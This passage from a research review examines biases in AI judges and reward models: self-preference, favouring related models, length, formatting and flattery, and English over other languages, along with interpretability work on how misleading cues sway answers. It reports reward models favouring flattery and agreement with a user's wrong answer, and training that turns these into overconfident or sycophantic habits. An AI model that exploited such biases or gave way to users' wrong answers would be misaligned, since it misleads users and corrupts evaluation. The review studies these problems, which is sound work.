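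| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5 | 24.2 | −11.7 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 | 84 |

The last column shows how often the judge picked the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models did so at least 80% of the time. Six of them favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured others' answers by more than 8, and three fell in between. Models that wrote better answers were not less biased either. Yang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often no less biased than weaker ones, or are even more biased.

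Their baseline corrects for sensitivity to order but not for a general preference in style, although they claim it corrects for both. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer and also writes the longest answers. It would pick its own answer 100% of the time. In pairs of other models' answers, the target would be the longer one half the time, so the baseline would be 50%. The judge would get a bias of 50 points even though it doesn't favour answers for being its own. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could mean that judges, including Claude itself, like its style less than the styles of GPT-5 and Gemini.

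The equal-quality labels are also approximate. Three people grouped answers of similar quality, and their groupings matched the automatic labels in 79.8% of pairs, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The breakdown by type of task is less reliable than the overall scores. It shows a Qwen3 reasoning model with a bias of 34 to 54 points on the three main types, which made up 86% of the requests, but the model's overall bias was 12 points.

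#### Choosing on one quality at a time

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the winner by majority. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than five specific choices. In four models that strongly preferred their own answers, this method reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes increased the bias.

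LongCat-Flash-Chat accounts for most of the gain, with a drop of 69.9%. The average for the other three must have been below 20%. Accuracy on clear-cut pairs stayed about the same, so the judges could still recognise a much better answer. But $\beta$ also shrinks if a judge becomes more sensitive to order on close pairs, and accuracy on clear-cut pairs wouldn't reveal that. The study did not test the remedy on judges that favoured other models.

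### Do other judges like the same answers?

A judge with a taste for its own style and a model whose style everyone likes produce the same result in Yang's test. Having every judge evaluate every writer can separate them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, described products, scientific papers and films. The same models then chose between each description and one written by a person. Żatuchin modelled the share of choices that went to writer $i$'s text when $j$ was the judge:

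$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much all judges like writer $i$, and $b_j$ is how much judge $j$ likes model-written text in general. $\gamma$ applies only when a model judges its own text, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining error. For products, models chose their own text over the human's 78.8% of the time and other models' text over the human's 77.5% of the time, so $\gamma$ was 1.3 percentage points.

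Across all three datasets, $\gamma$ was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more. The models' shared preference was much larger. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

The order of the options could have hidden a preference in individual comparisons. Order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about its own product descriptions, but 26% of its choices about other models' descriptions. The model therefore appeared 19.5 points less favourable to its own text. Among choices that stayed the same in both orders, it was 1.9 points more favourable.

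*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, did find self-preference with a similar control. It compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did, even after corrections for order and generosity. The results may differ because medical answers contain judgements, so a model ranking its own answer reads advice that matches its own judgements, whereas the product descriptions all used the same facts.

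Żatuchin makes a similar point about a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, where $\gamma$ was 14.8 points. Models chose between a retrieved passage and one that a model had written to help answer a question. A model's own passage repeated what the model already believed, so the experiment could not separate a preference for its own text from agreement with the content.

### What could cause the preference?

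Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one could be true of the same judge. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| The judge recognises its own text | Better recognition leads to more self-preference, and false labels can redirect it |
| The judge likes familiar text | It also favours similar text by other models, and changing the style weakens the preference |
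| The judge's answers are better | Independent judges and answer keys favour them too |
| The judge repeats its own errors | It defends its wrong answers most on hard questions and accepts similar errors by other models |

Familiarity has a standard measure, perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

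where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after reading the previous ones. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.25, it is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, since it chose tokens that it considered likely. According to Żatuchin, Wataoka and colleagues showed in 2024 that judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. Self-preference could then be a side effect of a taste for predictable text.

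Experiments that change the answers' style partly support this explanation. Żatuchin cites a 2025 study in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing some words with synonyms also reduced it. But when the judge paraphrased the competing answer, which should have made the two styles alike, both recognition and harmful self-preference increased. The paper explains that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge picks the one whose content it agrees with. Roytburg's baseline suggests that much of this agreement comes from errors the judge would also accept from other models.

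The evidence for recognition is weaker. Żatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. In the medical study, telling judges which model had written each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%, so hiding names is unlikely to solve the problem. Explicit labels can still matter, as they do for other named sources. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they can bias judges in either direction.

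### Favouring related models

If judges favour familiar text, they should also favour models trained on their output. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger one, then use the larger model, or a related model, as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this inflates the student's results.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the students. For students $i$ and $j$, with $W_{ij}$ as the win rate that judge $j$ gives to student $i$, the preference leakage score is

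$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right),\qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

and $\bar W_j$ is the same average for student $j$. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen2.5 14B students showed the same pattern. Both high scores involve Gemini, which might be more biased than the other two judges or just apply different standards. The score compares the judges only with each other, not with an independent measure of quality, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

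For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training answers:

| Relation between judge and writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

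The judges did little or no better than chance when asked to identify their own students' answers. But a small trained classifier correctly identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' training had left traces in the text. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had almost as much effect. A judge can therefore favour a related model's style without being able to identify the author.

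The training method mattered as well. The score was 23.6% when students imitated a large model's answers and 5.2% when they learned from its choices between pairs of answers. It was −2.7% when the students had no training and only saw four of the large model's answers in the prompt.

Family preference is easy to confuse with self-preference if a judge's own answers count as part of its family's. The medical study found a similar preference for family answers, but its calculation included each judge's own, so it could not show whether judges also favoured other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this problem because no judge scores its own output. Pombal and colleagues also excluded the judge's own answers from their family measure, and still found that judges were more lenient towards other models in their family than towards unrelated models.

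Outsiders can test whether a judge favours related models only if they know which models are related. Li and colleagues point out that most developers don't disclose their training data, so a judge may be scoring a model trained on its own outputs without anyone outside the company knowing.

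## Do model judges reward length and formatting?

A judge that favours the style of related models may be reacting to visible features such as length, bulleted lists or bold type. Longer answers often contain more content, so counting how often the longer one wins can't show whether a judge is rewarding content or padding. To find out, a researcher has to add filler to an answer, or cut content from it, and check whether the verdict depends on the length or the content.

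### Rewriting one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. The model then rewrote the result to tone the feature down. Because the researchers compared these two rewrites, any change that rewriting always makes, such as smoother grammar, should affect both versions.

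Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the versions, as did three people per pair. The models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier answer in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

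People shared some of these preferences. They mostly chose lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of the list pairs. But the LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With 100 pairs per feature, the human figures have a margin of error of about 10 points, so only large gaps like this one are informative.

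Rewriting an answer to make it longer can also change its content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the short answer says that exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress. The padded version also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, which some readers would find useful. Some of the 60.1% may reflect a reasonable preference for detail. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between extra length and their 2026 judges' verdicts on ordinary MT-Bench answers, but they did not vary the length deliberately.

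Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, found that audio models comparing spoken answers also had a significant verbosity bias.

### Setting the length difference to zero

Rewriting every answer on a leaderboard would be expensive, so leaderboards usually estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with its own. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the two models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request:

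$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers. The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the effect of length. Dividing by the standard deviation (sd) of the length differences puts them on a common scale, and the tanh function makes extra words count for less once the difference is large. The last term accounts for request $x$ being harder for one model than the other.

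Dubois and colleagues computed the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all requests. Suppose the strength term is −0.5, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and difficulty has no effect. The length term is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, so the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.5 + 0.76), or 56%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.5), or 38%.

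As a test, the researchers told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell below gives the win rate, in percent, before and after the length correction:

| Model | Concise prompt | Normal prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
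| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction nearly removed the effect of the instruction for Mixtral and cut the range for GPT-4 Turbo from 41 points to 10. But it cut Claude 2.1's range only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5's range grew slightly. The detailed answers from these two models may have been better, or the correction may have missed part of the length effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length could still move one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

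Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models, the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so removing the length effect could have lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave length more weight than the voters did.

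### Style on today's leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies a similar correction to its human votes. It estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses against other models. In August 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added terms to this estimate for length and for the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20.

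Length had the largest effect on votes, well ahead of the formatting features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The three researchers warned that their analysis was observational. If an explanation makes an answer both longer and better, the regression may treat some of the improvement as style. Arena later applied the method to emotional tone too, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

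According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the leaderboard for models that search the web has shown rankings without style correction by default since August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added two corrections for comparisons that begin partway through a conversation. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

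Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on human votes. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred answers with more formatting. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and correcting for formatting alone raised it from ninth place to fifth. Correcting for length alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote long answers, from fifth to tenth.

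Voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that voters associated the wait with more careful thought, but the slower models may have been better in ways the regression didn't account for.

Whether to remove these effects depends on the purpose of the ranking. A company that wants to know which chatbot its customers will enjoy should keep a preference for lists if they share it, but a company that wants to know which chatbot gives correct answers should remove it, assuming style and quality can be separated.

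### Padding a correct answer

Mathematics gives a cleaner test of length because a right answer stays right when it is made longer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested four recent reward models from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from 2023 based on DeBERTa. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each of a set of school mathematics problems 100 times. The researchers took one right and one wrong answer of similar length, averaging about 171 and 184 words. They then had Llama expand the right answer to about 477 words without changing its result.

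A reward model that ignores padding should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often at both lengths. The percentages of right answers that scored higher were:

| Reward model | Concise right answer | Padded right answer | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
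| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length. Its 83.7% score on padded answers came from choosing the longer one. The four recent models had the opposite bias and often preferred a short incorrect answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to discourage verbosity. A mild penalty for padding is reasonable, since few readers want 477 words when 171 are enough, but it should not outweigh correctness.

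#### Removing the length direction

The last column of the table shows the effect of editing the reward model's internal representation. Before it scores an answer, the model converts the text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states of the padded answers and of the concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. They scaled this difference to length 1 to get $\mathbf p$, and removed it from every hidden state $\mathbf h$:

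$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers each, with $\mathbf p$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $\mathbf h$ = (2, 1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the new state is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of the new state with $\mathbf p$ is 0, so the part of the model that assigns the score can no longer use that direction.

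For Skywork Qwen 8B, accuracy on padded answers rose from 71.0% to 81.4%, while accuracy on concise answers barely changed. The improvement for Skywork Llama 8B was not statistically significant. On RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had set the largest acceptable loss at 5 points, a generous margin.

They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same question, which is a common use of reward models. Removing the length direction improved the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate for four of the five models. On mathematics, it raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the large gains on deliberately padded answers mostly didn't carry over to ordinary ones.

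#### Biases that remain

All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer lowered its win rate against a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Removing a direction for doubt almost eliminated this penalty.

The models score one answer at a time, but the question can contain a list of options, and the models were also sensitive to the order of that list. DeBERTa favoured answers that matched the last option, while the recent models tended to favour the first over the last. Removing position directions helped only some models.

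Agreement with the user was harder to remove. The reward models favoured a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise get right. Removing a direction for agreement often made them less likely to accept a user's correct suggestion too. Each reward model's scores also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those language models.

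Some of these preferences may come from the human choices used for training. Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 2,500 comparisons from the training data of their four reward models. When only one answer had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that can't otherwise tell two answers apart will match people's choices most often if it always picks the one with a list, so a moderate preference in the data can become a much stronger one in the model.

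They then fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse. The average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### From the reward model to the model it trains

During training, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the trained model close to the original. For a given strength of penalty $\beta$, the best possible result for the trained model is

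$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R$ is the reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a short answer or a padded one of the same quality, and the reward model scores the padded one 0.2 higher. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the padded answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises from 50% to 88%. A slight preference in the reward model can thus become a strong habit in the model it trains.

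Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the effects of using a length penalty to counter length bias. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using the Skywork Llama 8B reward model and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170 and accuracy on MMLU stayed the same. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right.

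Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty led training to favor confident answers instead of long ones. Expressions of doubt add length, and the reward model already scored them lower. However, the penalty could also have lowered accuracy directly, by discouraging the model from writing out information that helped it answer. Repeating the training with a reward model that is neutral about doubt would help distinguish the two explanations.

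The same experiment shows that a model doesn't always pick up the preferences of the reward model used to train it. When Fein and colleagues gave Skywork Llama 8B two versions of a wrong answer, it scored the version that expressed no doubt higher at least 90% of the time. Yet training Llama with this reward model and no length penalty left its stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels.

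Length is also linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so rewarding brevity could favour them. But in the training experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

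A correction for length bias can also look successful on a test but fail in use. In 2025, Huang, Qiu and colleagues proposed fitting a curve of reward against length and subtracting it from the reward. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model that picks the best of several answers compares only answers to the same question. Among answers to the same question, the four recent reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of these models the correlation was stronger than before the correction. In a separate mathematics test, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

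Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such failures, even if the quality of every answer is known, because training leads the model to write different answers. They recommend checking the length, confidence and flattery of the trained model's answers as well as their accuracy. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough of these side effects to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

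### English against other languages

A judge may also favour an answer because of its language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on MMLU questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The judges chose between a right and a wrong answer.

When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap was larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics and engineering. These results show differences in ability, since a judge that reads Yoruba poorly will make more mistakes, but the mistakes need not favour either answer.

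To test for a preference, Zhou and colleagues put one answer in English and the other in another language, and compared accuracy in the two possible cases:

$$\text{English preference}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{English answer right}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{other answer right}}$$

If a judge is right 85% of the time when the English answer is correct and 65% of the time when the other answer is correct, its preference for English is 20 points. A weak but impartial judge might score 60% in both cases, which is a preference of zero.

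The judges mostly favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but the results varied when it was in the other language. Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B, trained as a multilingual judge, almost always favoured the other language. Zhou and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of the answers, except for GPT-5.1, which they tested in only one order because of its cost. The GPT-5.1 results may therefore include position bias.

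Judges may prefer English answers partly because they find them more predictable, just as a preference for low-perplexity text could explain self-preference. Zhou and colleagues found only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between a judge's preference for an answer and the answer's relative perplexity. Predictability can't account for the whole preference, because for the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

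## What inside the model produces these biases?

A preference for predictable text explains only part of why judges favour English answers. Comparing prompts with replies can't identify the other causes, so some researchers study the computation that turns a prompt into a reply. They need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so most of this work is on open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

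A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it has a hidden state for every token. Units called attention heads update a token's hidden state with information from earlier tokens, giving some of them more weight than others. The last token's final hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used to trace anchors, copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. For example, one prompt might contain the sentence "I think the answer is B" and the other might not. If copying an attention head's output from the run without the sentence restores the original answer, that head carried some of the sentence's influence. With $\ell$ as the logit of the original answer, the size of the effect is

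$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{with sentence}}}{\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with sentence}}}$$

If the logit is 5 without the sentence, 1 with it and 4 after the patch, the recovery is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

Steering adds a vector $\mathbf v$ to a hidden state, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h+\alpha\mathbf v$$

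The vector is often the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of prompt. Fein and colleagues, for example, removed a length direction of this kind from reward models.

Both methods can show that changing the model's internal state changes its answer, but steering may produce a bias through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Probes, a third method, provide even weaker evidence of causation. A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from the hidden states, and that information may have no effect on the model's answer. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) warns that internal features which predict wrong multiple-choice answers may not cause them.

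### Why some places in a prompt have more influence

In most language models, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, a rule called causal attention. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this rule favours the start of the prompt. The first token influences later ones both directly and through the tokens in between, and each layer adds more indirect routes. Under the paper's assumptions, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

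Real models don't reach this extreme. One reason is that position encodings, which tell a model how far apart tokens are, tend to favour nearby tokens. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add another. A layer doesn't replace a token's hidden state but adds to it, so part of the old state survives. They describe each layer as a mixture:

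$$R=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda A$$

Here $A$ contains the attention weights, $I$ leaves every state unchanged, and $\lambda$ is the share that comes from attention.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to every token it can see. The influence of the first, second and third tokens on the third token's state, in percent, is then:

| Layers | Attention only ($\lambda=1$) | Half the old state kept ($\lambda=0.5$) |
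|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 17, 17, 67 |
| 2 | 61, 28, 11 | 32, 24, 44 |
| 3 | 79, 18, 4 | 45, 25, 30 |

If each layer uses attention alone, the first token soon dominates. If each layer also keeps half of each token's previous state, then after three layers the beginning and end of the prompt have more influence than the middle. Language models show a similar pattern when they overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

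Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for each layer of real models and compared the predicted and measured influence of each position in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. The theory with $\lambda$ describes average influence across many texts and leaves out the parts of each layer that process tokens separately.

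### Influence is different from preference

These theories don't predict which option a model will choose from a list. If the first option has extra influence, this could help it when it is good and hurt it when it is poor. Yin and colleagues reported a pattern that would fit this explanation, although they did not look inside the models: models favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. Architecture alone can't determine the direction of the bias, because the same model favoured different positions depending on the options' quality.

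A general bias towards early text also can't explain why all three judges in *BayesJudge* leaned towards the second summary, or why Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much stronger preference for it than the other two.

A model may also choose an option and its letter in separate steps. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to find out when each choice becomes readable. The position of the winning option was readable in the middle layers, right after the last option in the list. The letter became readable only in later layers, close to where the model gives its answer. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in place, the early signal still followed the option's position.

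A preference for a position could therefore arise in the first step and a preference for a letter in the second. Wong and colleagues used patching to support the two-step account, but they did not measure either bias. Some causal evidence exists for the letter preference. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues that identified attention heads contributing to a preference for certain option symbols. Ok and colleagues do not establish what inside their 41 models causes the order effects.

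Causal attention can also create an order effect that involves no preference for any option. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) studies prompts in which the options come before the passage needed to answer the question. Because the passage comes later, the hidden states of the options can't include anything from it, so the model has less information to answer with.

### Shared heads for misleading hints

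Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied four kinds of hint, or cue, towards a wrong option in multiple-choice questions:

- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- a worked example in which the same question has the wrong label

These resemble the endorsements and wrong labels that other researchers have put in prompts more than they resemble option order or an irrelevant number.

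The researchers collected questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but wrongly with it. They patched attention heads one at a time, picked the eight that restored the most correct answers, and then patched all eight together on mostly new cases. This restored 92% of the answers in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B. Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%.

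Gupta and colleagues checked whether the cues share these heads by choosing the heads using three kinds of cue and testing them on the fourth. In Llama and Gemma, this restored 60% to 98% of the answers. However, no single head was essential. In four of five models, disabling the most important head they found reduced cue-following by at most one point more than disabling a random one.

The shared heads matter much less outside multiple-choice questions. On open questions, patching them restored 16% of the changed answers in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the best random set of heads restored 5%.

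### Pretraining or post-training?

In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Because people often prefer agreement, post-training could be what teaches models to follow misleading cues.

Gupta and colleagues found that the answer depends on the format of the test. The table shows how often a cue changed a correct answer to the suggested one, in percent, before and after post-training:

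| Model | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 71 → 25 | 2 → 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 → 58 | 0 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 → 19 | 46 → 15 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33 → 43 | 19 → 77 |

In plain text, Gemma and Llama both followed cues more often before post-training than after it. In chat format, post-training seems to create this tendency, but pretrained models rarely answer correctly in a chat format they haven't learned, which leaves few correct answers for a cue to change.

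The researchers also copied the relevant heads' weights from pretrained models into post-trained ones. In Tulu 3 8B, which is built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, cue-following was 81% to 82% with the copied weights and 80% without them. Those weights therefore don't explain the difference between the two models, although post-training may have changed the information that reaches the heads.

A little training can activate the heads in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama on 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. On questions where cues had misled the post-trained Llama, the fine-tuned model chose the suggested answer 86% to 94% of the time, up from about 20% before fine-tuning. Tulu's rate was 80% after its first post-training stage, which used 939,000 examples. Models can therefore start following cues in a chat as a side effect of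 learning to act as an assistant.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. The milder suggestions raised the suggested answer's probability by 7.5 points more after this stage than before it in Tulu 3 8B, and by 7.4 points more in OLMo 2 7B.

To locate this change, the researchers swapped attention patterns between each model's versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but only in six middle layers. The swap moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. In Tulu, swapping some random sets of layers initially moved the effect as much, so the result failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Those sets included layer 17, which contains the most important attention head for passing on the cue. New random sets without that layer all moved the effect less than 30% of the way.

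Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where a wider range of biases come from by swapping training data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on two sets of instructions each, repeated every run three times, and measured 32 biases, including anchoring.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. On a clustering score where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028. Even the groups based on pretraining overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could account for some of the difference. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

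A bias may come from pretraining but only appear after fine-tuning. One test measured whether a believable conclusion affects how a model judges a valid argument. OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero before fine-tuning, but afterwards OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning instructions, the bias in most models kept the direction associated with their pretrained version. Other biases may have a different origin, since judge models' preferences for certain scores were weak or absent before alignment training.

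### Would more confidence help?

When models are unsure, they change their answers more often in response to reordered options or an anchor in the prompt, so making them more confident might seem like a remedy.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects how readily it follows misleading cues. They measured confidence as the gap in probability between the correct answer and the next best option before the cue appeared. This gap predicted which answers would change, with an AUC of 0.69 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then steered models to be more or less confident, which worked without much loss of accuracy in 13 settings. Models followed the cues less when they were more confident in seven of those settings, and more in the other six.

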